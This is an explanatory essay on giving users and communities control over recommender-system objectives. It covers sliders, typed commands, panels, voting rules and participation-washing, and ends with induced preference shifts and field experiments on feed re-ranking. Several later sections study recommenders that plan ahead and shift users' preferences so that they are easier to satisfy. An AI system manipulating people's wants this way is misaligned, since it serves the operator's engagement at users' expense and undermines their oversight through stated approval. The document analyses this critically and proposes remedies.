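Satisfaction is no better as a test. König cites a 2018 study by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that even placebo controls with no effect on the feed may make users more satisfied. An operator could therefore add a slider that does nothing and still report higher satisfaction.

On average, participants in Wu and colleagues' study rated their control over the recommenders they already used at 2.77 out of 5, and their control over the mock-up at 4.51. But the mock-up had no working recommender behind it, so none of them had seen a slider change their own feed. They were also comparing years of using real apps with a guided tour of the mock-up by the researchers who designed it. Some said that just knowing the controls existed made them trust the platform more, even if they weren't sure what the controls did. One noticed that having so many controls made her think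 less about companies selling her data and more about how to adjust her feed.

Mia needs to see what her setting did to tell a real control from a placebo. The feed could show a note under video B, such as "first because of your setting; at 0.9 this would be second". Wu and colleagues tried something similar by putting a coloured icon on each video to show which type of data had contributed most to the recommendation. A user who gives one type of data more influence should then see more icons of that colour. Some participants liked the icons, while others expected them to be a nuisance when they only wanted to browse.

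Liu and colleagues' experiment shows why such feedback matters. The people who could only vote mostly agreed that they had seen a diverse set of articles, but their agreement dropped substantially after they saw a chart of the political leanings of what they had read. People with the sliders felt they had learned more about how news recommenders work but enjoyed the reading less. This may be because using the sliders took extra effort or because the articles were less congenial, and the experiment can't separate the two.

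Users still have to trust the operator that the feedback from its own software is accurate. An auditor could check it by creating pairs of test accounts with the same history, setting w to 0.9 on one and 0.5 on the other, and measuring how much their feeds differ.

### Describing oneself in the machine's terms

König's main objection is that even a control that works perfectly requires users to turn their goals into quantities the system can process. Few people know in advance what percentage of political variety they want, so they try different settings and see which feels right. König compares this to a psychometric test that users give themselves. They learn to see themselves through the system's categories, and the operator, which already tracks what they do, also learns what they think they ought to want. A measure meant to reduce the operator's power could therefore extend its monitoring.

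Some of Wu and colleagues' participants reacted much as König would predict. Two said that the fine distinctions between types of data made them feel "objectified". The mock-up also had a "Data Diary", which listed how participants' actions had changed their recommendations. Five people felt watched or on their guard because of it, but five found it informative, and one of them valued it as a way to know himself better. König accepts that setting such controls can help people reach more considered preferences, though he doubts that many will use them that way.

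His argument is stronger against some designs than others. Liu and colleagues' interface had 22 sliders, which together describe a person's politics in detail. Mia's has one, which sets how much being glad she watched should count. The worry about monitoring applies even to hers, because the operator can learn from a low w that she tends to regret what she watches, and an advertiser might pay to know that. A rule that the operator may use the setting only to rank her feed would help, as would storing the setting on her phone.

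König considers having software infer people's values from their behaviour, so that they needn't describe themselves. He points out that if someone regularly gives in to desires she would rather not have, the software may learn to satisfy those desires better. Kleinberg and his colleagues describe the same difficulty.

Plain-language instructions look like a better answer, since Mia could say what she wants in her own words. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for the Chinese technology company Alibaba, built such a system in *Interactive Recommendation Agent with Active User Commands*. Shoppers can type a comment on the products in their feed, such as "nothing over $50 and no more phone cases". A language model sorts the comment into what the shopper wants and what she doesn't, and marks each item as a strict requirement or a mild preference. A second program then removes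 products or adjusts their scores. The system stores these requirements and preferences and revises them when she types something new.

The company tested it for three months on the homepage of a large shopping platform. Negative feedback fell by 0.71 per cent, the variety of product categories people clicked on rose by 1.44 per cent, and the value of sales rose by 1.40 per cent. On the platform, 57 per cent of the commands were about what people did not want. People can otherwise tell a feed this only through a crude "not interested" button.

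This answers the first half of König's objection fairly well, because the shopper no longer has to do the translating. But the software still translates her words into its own categories, and she may not see the result. In offline tests with Taobao data, the categories were price, style, material and type of product. None of these can express a request for only things she wouldn't regret buying. The company also still counted sales as a measure of success. A typed command can therefore change what the feed selects without changing its objective, much like asking a chatbot for blunter answers.

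The second half of the objection is stronger when users give commands in words. An operator learns far more from "No more videos about dieting, I'm trying to recover" than from the position of a slider, and a system that remembers commands will store that one.

For Mia, a combination might work best. She could type that she wants to be glad she watched, and the feed could show that it will now count this as much as finishing, then let her confirm the change. She would still see the machine's terms, but only to check that they match what she meant. Once the feed had set w to 0.5, it would not need to keep her sentence.

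### Uses the designer did not plan

All these controls let a person choose among purposes that a designer has thought of. Delacroix and Veale want designers to leave room for other purposes too. They propose that developers measure a system's success at least partly by whether people use it in diverse ways. They draw on Alan Dix's work on "designing for appropriation", which advises designers to show what each feature is for, support users without controlling them, let them combine features with other tools and encourage them to share what they learn.

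Someone recovering from an injury might want to use HeartSteps to stay below a daily step limit. The app has most of what she needs, since it counts her steps and predicts how she will respond to a prompt, but its reward always goes up with more steps. If she could make the reward fall as she went over her limit, she could use the app to pace herself, which its designers never planned. Someone with an eating disorder might use the same freedom to walk far too much, so a health app would probably need limits on how far users could alter the reward.

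Delacroix and Veale don't specify how to measure diverse use. One could adapt the measure that Liu and colleagues applied to political articles, which is 0 when everything falls into one category and 1 when all categories are equally common. Suppose Mia's operator offered four values of w. If 97 per cent of users had the default and 1 per cent had each of the others, the score would be 0.12. If the shares were 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, it would be 0.92.

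A low score could mean that the default suits nearly everyone or that nobody can find the setting, and a survey would be needed to tell which. An operator could also raise the score without giving users any more say, by assigning them different values of w at random. To prevent this, the measure should count only settings that people chose themselves and kept after seeing the effects. Delacroix and Veale expect diverse use to conflict at times with ordinary measures such as accuracy. This is likely, because people who keep finding new uses for a system are harder to predict.

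## Setting the objective collectively

If Mia moves w to 0.5, her feed ranks the available videos differently, but creators keep making much the same videos. Most of their viewers still have feeds at 0.9, so creators do best with videos that people finish. Mia can only choose from what those other feeds have encouraged creators to make.

Other users also affect the predictions about her. Many feeds use collaborative filtering, which predicts what one person will like from the behaviour of people with similar tastes. In *Terms-we-Serve-with*, Rakova, Shelby and Ma cite the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen's argument that rights held by individuals cannot represent effects that arise across a whole population. Some of the people affected aren't users. If a navigation app saves drivers two minutes by sending them down a residential street, no driver's setting gives the residents a say.

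The feed also needs a default value of w for people who never choose one. The operator usually picks it, but the people affected could pick it together.

### From the people affected to a binding decision

The procedure begins with a list of who is affected. For Mia's feed, that means at least viewers and creators. Ekstrand and colleagues would let designers draw up the first list and then ask early participants whom it leaves out. In practice, organisers tend to recruit the people they can reach. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (*RelAItionship Building*, 2025) reviewed 37 AI projects that involved participants and found that researchers usually did the recruiting, mostly through organisations. One researcher told them that if you stay close to home, "you're just talking to the same people with the same interests". Drawing names by lot avoids this and also reaches people who would never volunteer.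 But a random sample of users would include few creators, so organisers should draw viewers and creators separately.

The participants then need to know what they may decide. Ekstrand and colleagues propose that users, creators and designers jointly decide which items a recommender system includes and how it prioritises them, what data it uses, who can opt out, and what its objective functions are. An objective function is the formula a system is built to maximise, like Mia's score. The group would first define the problem without assuming that a recommender is the answer. In the fullest version of the proposal, users and creators would have as much authority as designers to decide whether the finished system is fit to release.

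Their music example shows why this is difficult. Listeners may want to hear about new releases, artists may want their recent songs to displace old hits, and the operator needs a profit. Ekstrand and colleagues suggest that the group could rank its goals in a hierarchy, as long as the participants build it themselves. Somebody must also turn people's words into formulas, which can change their meaning. As a partial remedy, Ekstrand and colleagues describe work on social media and dating sites in which researchers took mathematical definitions of fairness back to the people whose content the sites recommend and invited them to formalise their own. They would start with small systems, because a design group of manageable size can hardly represent a worldwide population of users and creators, and lessons from small systems can inform large ones.

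Few people know what a feed with w set to 0.6 is like to use, so an uninformed vote on w would mean little. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) contrasts polls, which record people's present preferences, with deliberation, in which a small group hears evidence, argues and may change its mind. A panel choosing w for Mia's feed could try several values for a week each, then question creators about their income and the operator about its advertising revenue before voting.

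A vote is only advisory unless something obliges the operator to act on it. Rakova and colleagues propose changing the user agreement, which companies now write alone and can alter without telling anyone. Under their proposal, members of the affected communities would be paid to help draft the agreement, which would include a right to refuse parts of the system. For Mia's feed, it could commit the operator to apply the chosen w within a month and let an auditor confirm that it has. The agreement should also specify when users vote again. A yearly vote would give new users a voice, and a change to what counts as finishing a video should trigger an earlier one, because the previous vote was based on a different definition.

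### One hundred users and three values of w

The rule for combining people's views can decide the result. Suppose 100 users each name the value of w they want.

| Value of w | Users who want it | Video that comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | A |
| 0.6 | 25 | B |
| 0.3 | 35 | B |

If the most popular value wins, w stays at 0.9 and video A comes first. Sixty of the 100 users want a value that would put B first, but they lose because their votes are split between 0.6 and 0.3.

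The median is the middle value when all 100 answers are sorted, which here is 0.6. If people prefer values nearer their own, 0.6 also beats each alternative in a head-to-head vote. It beats 0.9 by 60 to 40, because the users who want 0.3 vote with those who want 0.6, and it beats 0.3 by 65 to 35.

The mean is about 0.62, which also puts B first, but people can shift it by exaggerating. If the 35 users who want 0.3 all claimed to want 0, the mean would fall to 0.51. The median would still be 0.6, so they would gain nothing by lying.

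These advantages depend on users choosing a single number and on each user disliking a setting more the further it is from the one they prefer. Some users might instead prefer either extreme to a compromise. A real formula also has many weights, and when several are set at once, there may be no option that wins a majority against every other. One majority can prefer option A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A. A panel can reduce the problem by voting on one weight at a time, though the order of the votes may then affect the result.

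Whoever writes the ballot has at least as much influence as whoever picks the rule. If the operator allowed only values from 0.7 to 1.0, the 60 users who wanted less would all choose 0.7. Even with every vote counted correctly, the median would be 0.7, and A would stay first by 0.48 to 0.46. Delgado and colleagues note that in studies of preference voting, technical experts often fix the options in advance, so participants can't express a wish that isn't on the list.

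### Food donations and voting models

People can vote on a default once a year, but not on thousands of separate decisions. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, tried a way round this with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit whose volunteers carry surplus food to organisations such as food pantries. Hundreds of organisations could receive any given donation. Sending it to the nearest one saves volunteers time, but sending it to the neediest may be fairer, and the people involved disagreed about how to balance the two.

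Lee and colleagues had three employees, six donors, eight recipients and six volunteers build models that would vote on their behalf. Much of the information came from comparisons in which a participant chose which of two possible recipients should get a donation. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, reports that many participants answered as many as 100 of these questions, and that the resulting models predicted people's choices between two recipients with roughly 90 per cent accuracy.

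When a donation arrives, each person's model ranks the possible recipients, and the system combines the rankings with the Borda rule, which gives each option points for its place in each ranking. With three options, first place earns two points, second place one and last place none. For the 100 users of Mia's feed, 0.6 would win with 125 points because nobody ranks it last, while 0.9 would get 92.5 and 0.3 would get 82.5. The 25 users who want 0.6 are equally far from the other two values, so each gives those values half a point.

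*WeBuildAI* reports that involving participants in the design made the process fairer, improved how the algorithm distributed food and taught them more about algorithms. Their involvement also exposed inconsistencies in the decisions that the organisation's staff had been making. These good results came from a favourable case, because the organisation was a charity with no advertising revenue to lose and everyone involved wanted the food to reach people who needed it.

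A model that votes for someone is also a kind of user model, and it can go out of date or misrepresent her. Unlike Mia with her profile, the participants built these models deliberately and knew what they were for. Delgado and colleagues call such models proxies and found that researchers turn to them because of practical limits. One researcher they interviewed explained that nobody can vote 100 times a day on where resources should go, especially when each decision has to be made in about a minute.

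*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) extends the idea in theory, suggesting the Borda rule for AI systems assembled from parts that different groups contribute. But the researchers assembled and ran their test systems centrally, and say they did not put collective governance into practice.

### People who lose the vote

At w = 0.6, 75 of the 100 users don't get the value they asked for. Most could accept the compromise, but a vote becomes harder to defend when the same people lose every time. If the vote sets only the default, anyone who dislikes 0.6 can choose another value for themselves.

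That doesn't work for things people have to share. Suppose the operator also shows the same page of 20 recommended videos to everybody. A median rule would fill all 20 places using the ranking at 0.6. A proportional rule would fill eight places using the ranking at 0.9, five using 0.6 and seven using 0.3. Each group would get some videos from the ranking it chose, but most of the page would come from the other two.

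*Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a procedure of this kind for public budgets. It builds on the Method of Equal Shares, which gives each voter control of an equal share of the budget and funds a project if its supporters can cover the cost between them. A minority can therefore win some projects even if it would lose every majority vote. Citizens also vote online in advance on how much of the budget should follow individual votes, how much should depend on judgements of a project's impact in various fields, and how much each field should count. Mia's fellow users would be choosing weights in the same way, although a city budget changes far more slowly than a feed.

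Neither a proportional rule nor a personal setting protects people whose needs the system predicts badly. If a feed has learned little about what deaf viewers enjoy, the videos they would enjoy will get low scores on both parts of the objective, and no value of w will help much. Some decisions also shouldn't go to a vote. A majority might vote to show fewer videos in a minority's language, so the agreement with the operator would need to rule that out beforehand.

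### Arnstein's ladder and later scales

An operator can describe anything from a survey to a binding vote as participation. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, writing about city planning in the United States, proposed an eight-rung "ladder of citizen participation" to tell such practices apart. *The Right to AI* (2025) applies it to AI. On the lowest two rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials try to educate or "cure" people and give them no influence. Informing, consultation and placation come next, and Arnstein called these tokenism because people may speak but cannot make anyone act. The top three are partnership, delegated power and citizen control. *The urban right to AI* (2026) notes that the ladder measures how power is distributed rather than how many people attend.

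Researchers have since made several scales of participation for AI. In 2022, Sloane and colleagues distinguished participation as work, as consultation and as justice. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) proposes a ladder with three rungs (being informed, consenting and having agency) and applies it to both users and people a system affects indirectly. Delgado and colleagues use four modes, which fit a decision about w well.

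| Mode | What it would mean for Mia's feed |
|---|---|
| Consult | The operator asks users which w they prefer, then decides |
| Include | A panel debates 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, which the operator has chosen |
| Collaborate | Users and the operator draw up the options together |
| Own | Users decide what the feed is for and how to make the decision |

*Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) places one-off surveys at the bottom of both Sloane's and Delgado's scales of participation, so Meta's questions to Reels viewers would count as consultation at most. *The urban right to AI* places transparency reports that come without enforceable rights of influence in the tokenistic middle of Arnstein's ladder.

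A higher place on a scale of participation isn't always better, and Delgado and colleagues say that handing ownership to participants need not be every project's goal. Their modes also don't fully capture whether a decision is binding. A vote among three values chosen by the operator ranks below a series of workshops in which users come up with their own. But the vote gives users more power if the operator must obey it and can ignore the workshops.

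### How often participants decide

Delgado and colleagues used their scale to assess 80 research papers on AI projects that reported using participatory methods.

| What participants could do | Projects, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Help shape the user interface | 80 |
| Help shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Give input on the type of model, its objective or its decision thresholds | 8 |
| Take part throughout the project | 3 |
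| Rule out the use of AI | 0 |

In 74 of the projects, the leaders chose who took part. Sixty-eight gathered people's preferences or values through methods such as surveys and interviews, and 57 of those did so only once. The papers all predate the recent growth of chatbots, so newer figures might differ.

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) provides a larger and more recent count, drawn from a public atlas of 131 projects. Participants helped formulate the problem in 85 projects and took part in governance in 72, but they were involved in model training in only 16 and in model development in nine. Three projects counted as co-governance, while 39 were led by communities. Participation in setting a project's purpose appears far more common than in Delgado's count, and participation in building the model about the same, but the two counts aren't directly comparable because Mushkani included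 only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions, mostly in public and humanitarian work. Mushkani also warns that the figures don't estimate how common participation is in AI generally.

Taking part in a system's design may also have no lasting effect if nobody maintains the system. Kim and colleagues interviewed five researchers, three of whom said that non-profits had stopped using the systems built for them, because the researchers had moved on or the non-profit had changed how it collected data. One of the five pointed out that maintenance gets little funding.

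### Public input on chatbots

Companies have consulted the public about chatbots more openly than about feeds. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) lists Collective Constitutional AI among projects that brought public input into AI development, but notes that most such efforts remain limited in scope. In that project, the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans in 2023 to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results. It later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to those it used to train its commercial Claude 3 models.

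In 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave, and compared their answers with its Model Spec, the document that describes the behaviour it wants. The company reported that people largely agreed with the document, and it revised some passages where they didn't.

Both exercises gave participants a say in the objective itself, which most participatory projects never do, and both led to changes. But Anthropic and OpenAI decided which results to adopt, and participants had no way to insist on a principle the companies left out. On Delgado's scale, the exercises therefore come closer to consulting people than to sharing the decision.

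### Participation-washing

Some critics think weak participation does harm. Sloane and colleagues warned in 2022 of "participation-washing", which Kim and colleagues explain as using participatory methods to benefit designers at the participants' expense and to manufacture consent for undemocratic decisions. Part of the complaint is that people already contribute to machine learning by labelling images and correcting errors, often without pay and sometimes without knowing it, and that companies could call this participation. In this sense, Mia participates every time she presses "not interested" in her feed.

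In *Power to the People?*, Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) are more hopeful about participation but share the worry that powerful organisations will co-opt it. They distinguish projects that use participants to improve an algorithm's performance from those that improve the design process or let a group explore what it needs. An operator can use participants to improve performance without giving up any power. They also mention Turkopticon, which lets people doing small paid tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk rate the employers who post them, so that the workers' contributions benefit the workers themselves.

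*Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (2024) argues that companies gain from a facade of participation because it helps them spread AI more widely. This is plausible for a company that holds one workshop and advertises it, but less convincing as an account of every project. A company that only wanted a facade would be unlikely to let participants change its formula.

Operators can answer the complaint about labour by paying people. Paying 100 panel members $25 an hour for two eight-hour days would cost $40,000. A company with millions of users can easily afford that, though a small charity may not be able to. But payment doesn't answer the complaint about power, because the operator could pay the panel generously and still ignore it.

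Several researchers interviewed by Delgado and colleagues replied that limited participation is still better than none. One admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours with users. That may be the best an academic with a deadline can do, and it can improve a product. But limited participation is better than none only if it doesn't displace a larger exercise. If Mia's operator held a two-hour workshop and then cited it as a reason to refuse an outside forum, its users would have been better off without the workshop.

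*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a ledger that links people's contributions to changes in the system. For Mia's feed, an entry might record that the panel voted for 0.6 in March and the operator applied it in April, or that the operator refused and gave a reason. If the ledger showed no resulting changes after a few years, that would embarrass the operator. A ledger can't by itself compel the operator to act, so it works best alongside a binding agreement or an organisation that can withdraw its cooperation, as the Scandinavian unions could.

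### Coordination without the operator's consent

Users who get no vote can still act together. On TikTok, readers have organised campaigns to interact with books by marginalised authors whose work they believe the algorithm suppresses. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) uses game theory to analyse when such campaigns should work. In the paper's survey of 100 users of recommendation platforms, 32 had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what other people saw.

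In their model, a system fills gaps in its knowledge by looking for patterns in users' ratings. Because it can't explore everything, it keeps only the strong patterns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 viewers like only comedy and ten like only sign-language videos, and that each rates what they like 1 and everything else 0. A pattern's strength is its singular value, which in this simple case is the square root of the number of fans, or about 9.5 for comedy and 3.2 for sign language. If the system drops every pattern weaker than 4, it learns nothing about the ten viewers' tastes and shows them comedy.

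Suppose 40 comedy fans agree to rate the sign-language videos 0.6. The second pattern's strength rises to about 4.1, so the system keeps it and shows the ten viewers what they want. The 40 still get comedy because they rate it higher. Ratings of 0.5 would raise the strength to only 3.8, too low for the plan to work, and ratings above 1 would make the system treat the 40 as sign-language fans. Fedorova and colleagues prove that a suitable rating exists under certain conditions, mainly that the minority's tastes differ enough from the majority's, and give an algorithm for finding one. With such a rating, the group improves some people's recommendations without making anyone else's worse.

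They also simulated a campaign using data from Goodreads, a site where people record their reading. They trained a language model to recommend young-adult books, then retrained it on data in which 80 per cent of the readers who mainly liked the 30 most popular books also added niche books and authors. The campaign significantly improved recommendations for the readers it was meant to help and barely changed the model's overall accuracy. Few real campaigns could recruit 80 per cent of mainstream readers, so the simulation suggests that the method can work but is weaker evidence that it usually does.

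A group of users could try to move B up Mia's feed by agreeing to finish every video like it. If that raised the predicted chance that Mia finishes B from 0.40 to 0.56, B would come first even at w = 0.9. But the group would have changed only a prediction, not the objective, and would have to go on finishing those videos to keep B first.

The operator might not mind such a campaign. Fedorova and colleagues show that if a platform's goal is engagement, a successful campaign also raises engagement, because the protesters interact with more content than they otherwise would. A protest that adds to viewing time puts little pressure on the operator to reconsider viewing time as its objective. Withholding engagement would hurt the operator more, but the protesters would have to give up the videos.

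Coordinated users also decide for people who have not asked them to. Campaigners choose which authors deserve a boost, and other readers cannot vote on the choice or appeal it. A group that wants to bury a rival's work under bad reviews can use the same mechanism, and so can one person with enough fake accounts.

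## Checking whether the system has changed what users want

Sliders, panels and votes all rely on what people say they want. But by the time anyone asks them, the feed has usually been choosing their videos for months, and it may have changed what they want. A change caused by the system's own outputs in this way is called an induced preference shift. If one has occurred, a user's approval of the feed may show only how effectively the feed has changed her preferences.

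### Two versions of Mia

Suppose Mia starts out wanting w = 0.5, which ranks video B first. The operator still shows her videos like A for a month. She gets used to them, and by the end she wants w = 0.8. If the feed had shown her videos like B, she would have stayed at 0.5.

| | Score for Mia at w = 0.5 | Score for Mia at w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos like A | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Videos like B | 0.50 | 0.44 |

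After a month of policy A, Mia tells the operator that she likes her feed, but she would have said the same after a month of policy B. Because each policy changes what she wants in a way that leads her to approve of it, her approval can't show which policy was better for her.

Mia's considered view has changed, so she isn't watching on impulse against her better judgement. The predictions about her haven't changed, and there is still only a 0.20 chance that she will call a video like A worth her time, but she now minds less. Asking Mia "Was this video worth your time?" would therefore still reveal something that asking "Are you happy with your feed?" would miss, unless her idea of what is worth her time changes too.

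*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes this kind of loop with two relations. A user's next internal state and her response both depend on her present state and on what the system recommends. The operator sees only her response, not her internal state.

Delacroix and Veale fear that people will come to fit their profiles, and call such profiles self-fulfilling prophecies. Suppose the operator's profile wrongly describes Mia as someone who cares mostly about finishing videos. The operator uses the profile to personalise her feed, and after a month the description is roughly true. An ordinary accuracy test compares predictions with behaviour, so the profile would pass. Tools meant to broaden people's views have the same weakness, because they too must predict what might change a person's mind.

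### Putting a penalty on preference shifts

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that, before releasing a new algorithm, operators estimate how it would shift users' preferences. The paper represents a person's preferences and each item as lists of numbers of the same length. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives the item's value to that person. Mia's score has this form, with w and 1 − w as her list and the two predicted chances as the video's list.

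To make the estimate, the researchers train a model on records of what a system offered and what people chose, so that it learns how preferences tend to develop. They then use the model to simulate users under the new algorithm. The simulated users choose from each set of recommendations, and the model updates their preferences after each choice. The method requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, since nobody can observe preferences directly.

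To judge the shifts, Carroll and colleagues name a few "safe shifts" that they are willing to trust and treat large departures from these as suspect, rather than trying to define a bad shift. One safe shift is no change. Another is the change that would happen if the system picked items at random, which they call the natural preference shift. They measure the distance between a policy's shift and a safe one by how much less the chosen items would have been worth to the person with the safe preferences. For Mia, a video like A is worth 0.52 after the shift and would have been worth 0.40 without it, a distance of 0.12. For B, the distance is zero.

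Finally, they build the penalty into the objective. The system maximises the sum of an item's value to the person as she is now, as she was at the start, and as she would naturally have become. If Mia would naturally have stayed at 0.5 and the three values have equal weight, A scores 0.52 + 0.40 + 0.40 = 1.32 and B scores 1.50, so the feed scores higher by leaving her preferences unchanged.

They tested the method on simulated users. The table shows the total value of the recommendations by each of the three standards.

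| Recommender | By users' current preferences | By their initial preferences | By their natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans for the long term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans for the long term, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-term planner got the most engagement by moving users to preferences that were easier to satisfy. Judged by users' original preferences, its recommendations had slightly negative value. The penalty largely prevented this. The paper describes the loss of engagement as slight, but a fall from 7.49 to 5.28 is about 30 per cent, which few companies would accept voluntarily.

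The simulation shows that the method can work, but it gives little evidence of how often real feeds shift people in this way. The researchers designed it so that a long-term planner would gain from changing its users. De Pasquale and colleagues say that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, the kind most likely to plan this way, are still largely experimental. The one-step planner also shifted people in the simulation, though less. The method also has a conceptual problem, because the random feed it uses as a baseline influences people too. And the penalty would count against a feed for introducing someone to jazz if she would never have found it at random.

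### Which Mia should decide

The penalty gives weight to Mia's earlier preferences without a justification for doing so. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem by extending the standard model of reinforcement learning so that the way a person judges outcomes can change, including through the system's actions. The paper says that a system influences someone if her preferences develop differently from how they would have if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive to influence if every policy that is best by that objective influences the person. A situation is "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is best by every set of preferences the person could have. Mia's situation is ambiguous because she would choose B at 0.5 and A at 0.8.

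One could add up Mia's satisfaction month by month, treating her scores as monthly satisfaction. This requires the large assumption that 0.1 means as much to her before the change as after it. Videos like B give her 0.50 every month. Videos like A give her 0.40 in the first month, before she has changed, and 0.52 in each later month. After six months the totals are equal at 3.00, and from the seventh month A is ahead. A system that plans six months or less ahead therefore gains nothing by changing her, while one that plans for a year does. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases with two sets of preferences: if a person will be easier to satisfy on average after the change, a system that plans far enough ahead has an incentive to cause it.

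Shorter planning does not reliably solve the problem, though. A system that plans only one step ahead may serve clickbait, which gets clicks now but later makes people distrust everything the system recommends. Planning further ahead would reveal that loss of trust.

The 2024 paper compares eight standards. The table applies them to a year of Mia's feed.

| Standard | Whose preferences count | Best for Mia over 12 months | Main weakness |
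|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hers at each moment | A, 6.12 to 6.00 | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final | Hers at the end | A, 6.24 to 6.00 | Ignores what she originally wanted |
| Initial | Hers at the start | B, 6.00 to 4.80 | Can hold her to views she would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the system | B, if she would have stayed at 0.5 | Gives up on helping her do better than that |
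| Constrained real-time | Hers at each moment, if the system leaves their natural course alone | B, on the same assumption | Often allows the system to do almost nothing |
| Myopic | Hers now, ignoring later effects | B | Misses delayed harm and can still change her |
| Privileged | One set that somebody declares correct | A if the declared w is above 2/3, otherwise B | Somebody has to choose the set |
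| Unambiguous desirability | Those of everyone she could become | Neither | Often allows only inaction |

The initial standard seems to protect Mia best, but its result depends on which moment counts as initial. If another app had already moved her to 0.8 before she joined, the standard would favour A and keep her there. The standard can also make people miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate being one. A system that served only his initial wishes would push him into poetry and keep him writing.

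Unambiguous desirability requires that no version of Mia that she could become would prefer the system to have done nothing. Suppose doing nothing means showing a feed in date order, with half the videos like A and half like B. That feed is worth 0.45 to Mia at w = 0.5 and 0.48 at w = 0.8. More of B would make Mia worse off at w = 0.8, and more of A would make her worse off at w = 0.5, so only the half-and-half mix meets the standard. The operator could still improve the feed by finding a video that people both finish and value more. This standard would suit a cautious regulator, but it would rule out almost any feed that trades one part of the objective against the other.

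Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. They also observe that a different story can change people's intuitions even when the mathematics stays the same. Suppose a HeartSteps user dislikes walking, gets a month of prompts and comes to love it. Many people would call this a success, yet her scores before and after could match Mia's exactly, so no formula based only on the scores could distinguish the two cases.

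### The reply that everything shapes preferences

Sceptics can reply that Mia's wants were never free of outside influence. Her school, her friends and years of advertising shaped them before she opened the app, and a feed in date order would have kept shaping them. In this view, people have no more reason to complain that a feed changes them than that a city does.

Carroll and colleagues argue that most systems people use will affect their preferences whether or not anyone intends it, and that influence may be the main purpose of a teaching assistant or a therapy chatbot. It is therefore unreasonable to demand that a feed leave its users unchanged, but some kinds of influence are still more worrying than others. A friend who gets Mia interested in opera gains little from her new taste, whereas an operator that sells advertising gains whenever she becomes more willing to keep watching, and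 can test many versions of the feed to find the one that makes her so. The law already treats some influence as manipulation, but a slow change of taste is hard to fit into that category.

Consent matters here too. Unlike a HeartSteps user, Mia never asked for help to change, so a shift in what she wants that favours the operator's revenue deserves an explanation, even if she is now content.

### How far feeds move people

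The best recent field experiments measured political attitudes rather than what people want from a feed. They are still the closest available evidence on how much re-ranking a feed changes the person using it.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds on X during the 2024 American presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. After three days without changes, the extension spent seven days moving these posts down for some people and adding more of them for others, while control groups kept their ordinary feeds. Of the 1,256 people who finished, those who saw fewer of these posts rated the opposing party 2.11 degrees warmer than their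 control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers equate each change with roughly three years of the long-term rise in hostility between the parties. The study was published in *Science* in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

That effect is small, given that the first group saw about 91 per cent fewer of the targeted posts than its control group. The estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. But 74.2 per cent of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, so people are unlikely to detect such a change on their own.

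Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer test on Facebook, Reddit and X. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to a control group or to one of five alternative rankings, which promoted constructive posts, added reliable news or favoured content likely to appeal to both parties. After up to six months, the alternatives together had reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th to about the 51st percentile. Seven of the ten main outcomes showed no significant change. The researchers expect a bigger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking itself, because creators would adapt to it and people would also see it on their phones. This is plausible, but the experiment couldn't test it.

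In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to either X's own algorithmic feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions on an index of policy and current events, or from the 50th to about the 55th percentile. For example, 25.2 per cent of them called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Neither group changed its party loyalties. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer than several weeks to shift.

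Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues explain this partly by noting that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. The two groups also differed from the start, which may account for some of the asymmetry. About three-quarters of participants were already using the algorithm, which was the default, and the rest had opted out.

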